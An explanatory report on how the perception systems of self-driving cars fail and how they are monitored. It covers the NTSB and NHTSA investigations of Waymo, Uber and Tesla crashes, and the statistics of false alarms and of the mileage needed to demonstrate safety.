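On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account. The child got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between her car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

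Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

Waymo doesn't name the model. It may be NIEON, a model from earlier work by Waymo researchers that represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the road. The Robot Report notes that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo did not release a video. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school camera, but its preliminary account gives no impact speed.

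If the Waymo and an attentive person both brake at 7 m/s² and reach the child at the same point, the Waymo needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the person needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. The claim therefore implies that the person would have started to brake roughly 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo did.

That is plausible. If the Waymo took 0.5 seconds to start braking, for example, the modeled human driver took 0.8 seconds. The simpler driver model in the United Nations regulation takes 1.15 seconds and would have hit the child at the full 17 mph. Waymo's comparison therefore does not obviously assume too slow a reaction from the human driver. But a few tenths of a second separate a light contact from a serious one, and Waymo has not published the timings for this collision.

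The comparison also starts both drivers at the same speed. Under the same assumptions, the child came into view 7.4 metres before the point of contact. The human who takes 0.8 seconds to brake would then have these results:

| Speed when the child appears | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1 m short |

A careful driver passing a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might well have been going slower than 17 mph. Arriving later could also have helped, because the child came from the car's left and had almost crossed its path when it hit her near its right headlight. Waymo's figure may be right about how quickly a person would have reacted, but it doesn't estimate how fast that person would have been driving.

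NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a federal investigation on 28 January, covers whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. It also covers how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it does after an impact. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The car would have covered those 40 feet in under 2 seconds, so its speed just before it left the 15 mph zone is relevant, but the NTSB's account doesn't give it.

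If Waymo's account is correct, a monitor for missed detections would not have helped, because the perception system detected the child immediately. A monitor for risky scenes might have helped by slowing the car beside a row of vehicles that could hide a child. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

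## Crash and defect investigations

Investigators can work out why a particular vehicle failed, which benchmarks and stopping-distance calculations cannot do. They use sensor logs, software logs and video to reconstruct what the perception system reported and when, and how the vehicle responded. In the United States, the NTSB determines the probable cause of individual crashes and recommends changes. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for defects that many vehicles share. It begins with a preliminary evaluation, can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. Manufacturers usually carry out recalls of driving software by updating it.

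An investigation can also rule out the software as the cause of a crash. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman after its driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without that finding, the crash could easily have been mistaken for a perception failure.

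Investigations can't show how often perception fails, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong and rarely see the drives on which the same error did no harm. Uber's test cars had driven an 11-mile loop in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there. The crash shows how the software could fail, but not how often it had made the same mistake on earlier laps when no one was in the car's path.

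### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself around that loop at about 45 mph when it hit a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

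The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The distances in the table are estimated from the car's recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
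| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72–51 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded that object's past positions. After each new label, it therefore often predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

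The label "other", meaning an unknown object, did not help either, because Uber's software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Open-world detectors are trained to assign an equivalent label, "unknown", which is useful only if the planner allows for the possibility that the object will move.

Even if the software had correctly labeled the pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from a person's observed speed, after continuously tracking that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking.

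The sensors worked, and the system reported no faults during the trip. In the video from the car's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, more than 3 seconds after the radar first detected her. This is only one night-time case, but it shows how adding lidar and radar to a camera can help in darkness.

A monitor that checked whether labels stayed consistent over time would have had a strong signal. If it had noticed the labels switching 3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 57 metres away, and had made the car brake gently at 3 m/s², the car would have reached the woman's path at about 17 mph and more than a second later than it did. She was crossing from left to right and the car hit her slightly right of its centre, so she would probably have been clear of it by then. However, labels may also switch on harmless objects, and a car that slowed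 for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and might surprise the drivers behind it.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers had designed the car to avoid unnecessary hard braking. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it was a response to concerns about false alarms. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

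In Tempe, action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. When the suppression ended, the software calculated that the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

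Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference at that point. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, so a car that began to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. According to police measurements, the road and tyres allowed much harder braking, about 9 m/s². If the car had braked that hard after a 0.3-second delay for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 19 mph, with roughly a quarter of the energy.

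When the software first labelled the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. From 45 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits, so it had enough room, but the software did not predict that the bicycle would enter its lane.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system turned off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk past, and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, and real sensors at night would probably have done worse.

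The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the perception software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show, and had looked down for most of the last 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Counting perception failures by official probable cause would therefore omit this crash, which is one of the clearest examples on record.

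After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator in the car.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Unlike Uber's test car, Tesla's cars have a separate monitor meant to detect perception failures, and NHTSA is investigating whether it works. Tesla's most capable driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene.

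When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA opened its current engineering analysis with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The alleged defect is that the detection system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, so the investigation concerns the monitor as well as the driving software.

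The fatal crash that led to the investigation happened on 28 November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona. According to CBT News, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her vehicle after a rear-end collision, and the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare. The driver may therefore have failed as a backup for the same reason the cameras failed. A driver is a useful backup for software errors in clear weather, but much less useful when glare or fog affects both the driver and the cameras.

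Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation that October, after identifying four crashes. The other three involved Model 3 cars, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, and one report alleged an injury.

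By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in similar conditions where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The perception system and its monitor therefore failed together in at least some of these crashes, which is plausible if both depend on the same images. A monitor can detect fog from a loss of contrast even when the detector can't pick out objects in it, but only if the monitor has learned what dangerous fog looks like. If dust makes a road appear empty and evenly lit, the detector may report no vehicle while the monitor classifies the view as clear. Radar would provide a separate check in fog and dust.

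Tesla's analysis indicated that the updated system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It might only have warned the driver somewhat earlier in those three, without preventing the crash. Tesla did not claim any effect on the other six. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of dangerous conditions that the update detects, because the sample includes only crashes and leaves out every drive on which a warning came in time or the driver slowed down anyway.

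On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation with a document of the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It records Tesla's main technical claim, made on an earnings call in April 2025, that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The term appears to mean that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture. This could help, because a sensor that records 4,096 levels of brightness may preserve detail that a picture with 256 levels loses. But a pixel saturated by glare contains no detail in either form, and fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens.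 NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update to the degradation detection system, or to which cars.

### The regulator's questions about the monitor

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each version, NHTSA asked for the sizes of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, the alarm threshold, and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Researchers use these counts to calculate recall, precision and false positive rate, which would show how a monitor in millions of cars performs on Tesla's own tests.

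The letter also asks Tesla to divide the response into intervals:

- from when fog, glare or a similar obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage
- from the first detection to the driver's alert
- from the alert to disengagement

NHTSA wants to know whether the car slows, brakes or steers at or before disengagement, which could matter more than the wording of any alert. Suppose fog limits the cameras to 60 metres. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used in the earlier calculations, a car that brakes automatically can stop within that distance from about 57 mph. If the car has to wait for a driver, who takes 2.7 seconds on average to respond, the limit is about 32 mph. A monitor that slows the car as soon as visibility drops therefore protects much better than one that only alerts the driver.

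In 2024, Tesla made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have made the change because the alert appeared too often in harmless conditions, which would teach drivers to ignore it. But a driver who relies on FSD may not be looking at the screen and could easily miss a silent yellow message.

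Another request concerns a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document isn't public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. Electrek has stronger evidence of what Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, believed. In messages to the outlet's editor, he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed when Tesla switched to cameras alone, and that ordinary radar made the system less safe.

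NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The monitor relies on the driver as its fallback, and a driver who believes the car can handle a whiteout has less reason to take over when a yellow message appears.

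Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on individual crashes, "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and efforts to reduce false alarms. Tesla still had to provide the monitor's error counts and response times by the August deadline. NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the case.

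### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the company's recalls concern what the car does by itself. The recalls also show why it matters to distinguish failing to detect an object from failing to respond to it properly.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo recalled 672 cars the following month. It said that the software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do, and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The car had therefore detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it, so a monitor for missed detections would not have raised an alarm.

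A damage score is reasonable because without one, a car might brake hard for every plastic bag or overhanging twig. But the score requires the car to judge what an object is before responding to it, which category-free detection is meant to avoid. A mattress could get a low score for the same reason the pole did. The software also needs to treat any object it can't assess as solid.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. Chains and gates probably cause different problems. At 20 metres, a chain one centimetre thick is only about one pixel high in the example camera used earlier. The beams of the example lidar are 12 centimetres apart at that distance, so they might hit the chain in only a few places. A closed gate is much larger and should produce a clear return. If a car hits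 one, its software may have classified the gate as background, predicted that it would open, or detected a gap between the bars that was not there.

The May 2026 recall concerned cars that could drive onto flooded roads. A car must judge the water's depth as well as detect it, but the surfaces of a harmless puddle and a deep flood can look the same to a camera, and lidar also works poorly on wet surfaces. The car has to estimate depth from other clues, such as how far the water extends, whether it covers the kerb, and the road's height on the map. A cautious response can work even when the estimate is poor, because the car can stop and take another route.

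Stopped school buses are a different case because they are large, familiar and usually bright yellow. In Atlanta and Austin, people documented Waymo cars driving past buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB is also investigating.

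The cars had probably detected the buses, but the perception system may have failed to recognize the lights or the stop arm, for example because another vehicle hid them or the bus was at an unusual angle. Fixing that would require better perception or a monitor for the bus's signals. Alternatively, the system may have recognized the signals correctly while the planner applied the wrong rule, perhaps because the car had already begun to pass. That would require a change to the planner. Engadget's account doesn't establish which failure occurred, and NHTSA is trying to find the cause as part of its query.

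The update may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. If people reported incidents for 2 months before the update and 6 months after it, and the update halved the rate of incidents, about 60% would still have happened afterwards. Reports may also have increased because the fleet grew or schools started to watch for violations more closely. The reports do show that the update did not eliminate the problem, which is serious because children may be crossing in front of the bus.

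### Other stationary objects

Avride, another robotaxi developer, has also had cars collide with stationary objects. Waymo's collision with a pole shows that investigators need the car's logs to tell whether it failed to see such an object, even when it had time to examine it. The software may have missed the object, placed it slightly to one side of its real position, classed it as harmless, or planned a path that passed too close.

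The last of these is especially likely with objects that stick out a little way into a lane. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that partly blocked the car's lane. A detector's box around such a bollard can pass the usual IoU test even if its edge is 20 centimetres too far from the road, which is enough to cause a collision if the planner leaves a narrow gap.

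### Braking for nothing

NHTSA also investigated the opposite error, opening a preliminary evaluation in 2022 of Tesla cars that slowed down unexpectedly. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, the same day it sent Tesla the questions about poor visibility. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the case covered about 695,000 cars and that NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard.

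This finding is about harm and doesn't show how often cars braked for nothing. They could have done so thousands of times and still caused few injuries, because the danger depends on how hard and how long the car brakes and how closely another vehicle is following. If a car slows at 3 m/s² for one second before its software corrects itself, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about 3 metres of the gap. If the car instead brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s until it stops, a following driver who brakes equally hard after the same 1.5 seconds needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision.

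The decision therefore gives some support to cautious monitors that ease off the accelerator when an image is doubtful, but much less to full emergency braking on weak evidence. The NHTSA investigation of Freightliner trucks involves a more dangerous kind of false alarm, in which some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

Efforts to reduce false alarms also come up in investigations of missed hazards. Uber added its one-second delay because of false alarms. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether it made the system miss more real hazards. Developers hear complaints about false alarms every day from drivers and test operators, but a missed hazard may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt. A team that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore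 tend to make the system too slow to react, unless it also tests how often the system misses hazards.

### What the cases share

The objects in these cases were mostly familiar, such as a pedestrian with a bicycle, cars ahead, a utility pole, gates and school buses. None of the best-documented failures began with a chair, a mattress or a similar object on the road, which is what most of the benchmarks test. The conditions, however, were often unusual, such as a person crossing where the software did not account for pedestrians, a car obscured by dust, or a pole where the map showed open road.

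These cases suggest that a monitor designed only to flag new categories would have missed most of the failures that regulators have examined so far. Monitors for visibility, unstable labels and risky scenes would have been more relevant. However, the cases may underrepresent failures on unfamiliar objects. Debris contributes to many crashes, but a car that damages its bumper on a fallen ladder is unlikely to attract a federal investigation.

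In several cases, the software registered the object before the collision, and the weakness lay in how it responded. Uber's car tracked the woman for more than five seconds. Waymo's cars registered the utility pole and, by Waymo's account, the child in Santa Monica. A better detector alone would not have corrected a planner that treated unknown objects as stationary or a scoring system that classed a pole as soft.

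Uber's and Tesla's systems also relied on a person who had too little information or too little time. Uber's operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any alert came immediately before the collision. Such alerts leave far less time than the 2.7 seconds drivers take on average to begin responding.

### Where the records are silent

Outside the Uber case, the public can rarely tell what the perception system reported before a crash. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the Tesla visibility investigation were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

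A crash near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026 would be especially informative. Before four in the morning, a lorry overturned on a motorway and blocked two lanes. A Tesla Model 3 hit the lorry's underside and a man who had stopped to help, killing him and two of the Tesla's passengers. Tesla told NHTSA that a driver assistance system was engaged and that the car had been travelling at about 114 km/h, according to Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA*, a Romanian report based on Electrek's reading of the filings.

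An overturned lorry is a familiar object with an unfamiliar appearance. Its underside shows axles and a chassis instead of doors and lights, and there was little light on it that night. At 114 km/h, the Tesla needed nearly 90 metres to stop with hard braking. The crash could have involved a missed detection, a late detection, or a correct detection followed by the wrong response. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the crash description, software version and information about operating conditions confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened or whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD.

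Tesla withheld the same three items after a Model X left the road and hit a traffic light pole in Naples on 30 September 2026, killing a passenger, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Tesla also told the regulator that it had video and vehicle data. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting details of their software from competitors, but that interest is much weaker for basic facts such as whether and at what distance the car detected the object, and when it warned the driver.

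Some crash information may not exist. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out that if a crash is severe enough to destroy a car's communication equipment, Tesla's automatic reporting system may never receive a report of it.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing facts. For each crash in poor visibility, Tesla must state how many visibility alerts the car gave, whether they were visual or audible, and how much time passed between the last alert and the crash. It must also supply video showing the driver display and the car's planned path. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep these answers confidential too, in which case the public would get only a redacted version.

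## Failure rates and the statistics of rare events

Investigations explain how individual cars failed. A developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor also needs to know how often it raises false alarms, how often it fails at the same time as the detector, and how much driving it would take to demonstrate either rate.

### False alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags about 360 normal frames an hour. To raise only one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it could flag no more than one normal frame in 36 million. The threshold in Keser and colleagues' benchmark flags 5% of ordinary street scenes, nearly two million times that rate.

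Whether one false alarm per 1,000 hours is acceptable depends on the size of the fleet. A person who drives an hour a day would get one about every three years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 12 hours a day would get 36 false alarms a day.

These figures count every flagged frame as a separate alarm, but flagged frames tend to come in runs. The table assumes that the monitor flags 1% of frames and that each flagged frame has a fixed chance of being followed by another.

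| Chance that the next frame is also flagged | Separate false alarms per hour | False alarms lasting at least three frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | 356 | One every 28 hours |
| 10% | 324 | 3 an hour |
| 50% | 180 | 45 an hour |
| 90% | 36 | 29 an hour |

If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing from one frame to the next, requiring three flagged frames in a row removes only 7 of the 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten would still leave 14 an hour, and a car at 30 m/s would travel 27 metres between the first frame and the tenth.

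Filters work better if they use how an object's image changes as the car moves. A drop of water stays in the same place on the lens, while a real obstacle grows in the image as the car approaches, so tracking software can discard the drop. It can't discard the shadow of a bridge this way, because the shadow grows too.

### Why most alarms can be false

When hazards are rare, even a good monitor is wrong in most of its alarms. If a car meets *h* hazards an hour, the monitor catches a share *r* of them, and it raises *f* false alarms an hour, then

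precision = rh / (rh + f)

Suppose a car's detector misses one hazard every 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches 95% of these missed hazards. If the monitor also raises one false alarm every 10 hours, about one alarm in 106 is justified. For half the alarms to be justified, false alarms would have to be as rare as the hazards the monitor catches.

Road debris gives some idea of how rare the targets are. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and, by the AAA Foundation's figures, have 50,000 debris-related crashes, or about one per 60 million miles. Harmless encounters with debris must be far more common, but they don't appear in crash records.

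Low precision is acceptable if the response is mild enough. An alarm is worth acting on when

precision × harm prevented > (1 − precision) × harm caused

If an unnecessary response does a thousandth of the harm that a necessary one prevents, a precision of just over 0.1% is enough for the responses to do more good than harm. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition. Alerts to a driver need much higher precision, because a driver who gets 105 false alerts for every real one will start ignoring them.

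### When the detector and the monitor fail together

A hazard is most dangerous when the detector misses it and the monitor raises no alarm. The probability of this is

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(monitor overlooks it, given that the detector missed it)

Suppose the detector misses 1 hazard in 100 and the monitor overlooks 1 in 20. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1 hazard in 2,000. If the monitor overlooks half of the hazards that the detector misses, both fail on 1 in 200, although neither component's overall error rate has changed.

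This can happen even if neither component influences the other, because a shared condition such as darkness can cause both to fail. Suppose 2% of hazards are dark objects on unlit roads, and on these the detector misses half and the monitor independently overlooks half. On the remaining 98%, the detector misses nothing and the monitor overlooks about 4%. The detector's overall miss rate is still 1 in 100 and the monitor's is still about 1 in 20, but the rate at which both miss the same hazard is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

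A monitor's value to a particular detector therefore depends on the share of that detector's misses it catches. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, three monitors together failed to catch slightly more than half of the detector's errors on ordinary images, which matches the pessimistic case above.

Measuring this share takes a lot of data. A detector that misses 1 hazard in 100 will miss only about 100 in a test of 10,000. If the monitor overlooks 5 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's true miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The joint failure rate could then be from about 1 in 6,100 to 1 in 890.

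### How many miles are enough

Developers can also test the whole vehicle by driving it and counting failures. If failures occur independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λn). Driving far enough for this probability to drop to 5% gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

A fleet that covers this distance without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below *λ*. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied an equivalent formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

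After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* used the rule to estimate that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match an average driver. The estimate assumed 50,000 rides a week and no new defects from software updates. The fleet has since grown much faster than assumed.

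Each death raises the distance that a fleet needs to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it requires observing about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries would need only about 4 million miles to show that its rate is lower.

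The same formula applies to monitors. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a developer has to run it for 3,000 hours without a false alarm, which can be done on recorded drives. To show that the detector and the monitor together miss fewer than 1 hazard in 2,000, the developer needs about 6,000 hazards in a row with none missed by both. If one hazard occurs per 1,000 hours, collecting that many on the road would take six million hours. Developers can stage hazards instead, but then the result depends on how well the staged hazards represent real ones.

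### New software and new surprises

The mileage formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate. Koopman told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power and that recent driving makes up most of the total.

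If Waymo reset its mileage count every 20 million miles, it could never use the rule of three to show a death rate below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Pooling mileage across releases avoids this but can hide a bad release among the miles of good ones. Counting some of the old mileage seems reasonable, since an update to the pick-up software gives little reason to doubt that the car still brakes for pedestrians, but there is no agreed way to decide how much should count.

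For serious injuries, restarting the mileage count with each software release is more practical. Human drivers on comparable roads have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a release does better. Waymo's total grew from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, or about 16 million a month. However, this test only shows that a release beats the human average. Waymo has had about one such crash per 90 million miles, so an update that doubled that rate could go unnoticed for a year.

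Unfamiliar situations cause a different problem, because developers can fix only the ones that have already come up. Consider two fleets that each meet a surprise every 100,000 miles on average. One faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles. The other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. If developers permanently fix each kind after its first appearance, this share of the original surprise rate remains:

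| Miles driven | 10 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.99% |
| 10 million | Under 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 271 million | Practically none | 97% |

The second fleet has a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises, in which events that are each very rare together make up a large share of the total. After 10 million miles, its engineers have fixed about 100 problems and improved the car by 0.1%. Real fleets face a mixture of the two distributions, so they tend to improve quickly at first and then slowly.

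Waymo's recalls for a utility pole, gates and flooded roads fit this pattern but don't prove it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. The events that software isn't prepared for aren't always unusual. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars disengage or crash are routine for people.

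The Good-Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, can roughly predict how often a fleet will meet new kinds of surprises. The estimate is the share of recorded events whose kind has occurred exactly once. If a fleet logs 200 surprises and 60 of them are of kinds seen only once, about 30% of the next surprises should be of new kinds. The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events, and it holds only while the cars keep driving in the same conditions.

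### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety data hub is the largest public record of driverless mileage. Through June 2026, it covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

The hub compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot between areas. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

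The next table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

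The interval for serious injuries is wide because it rests on about 3 crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. A fleet no safer than average drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

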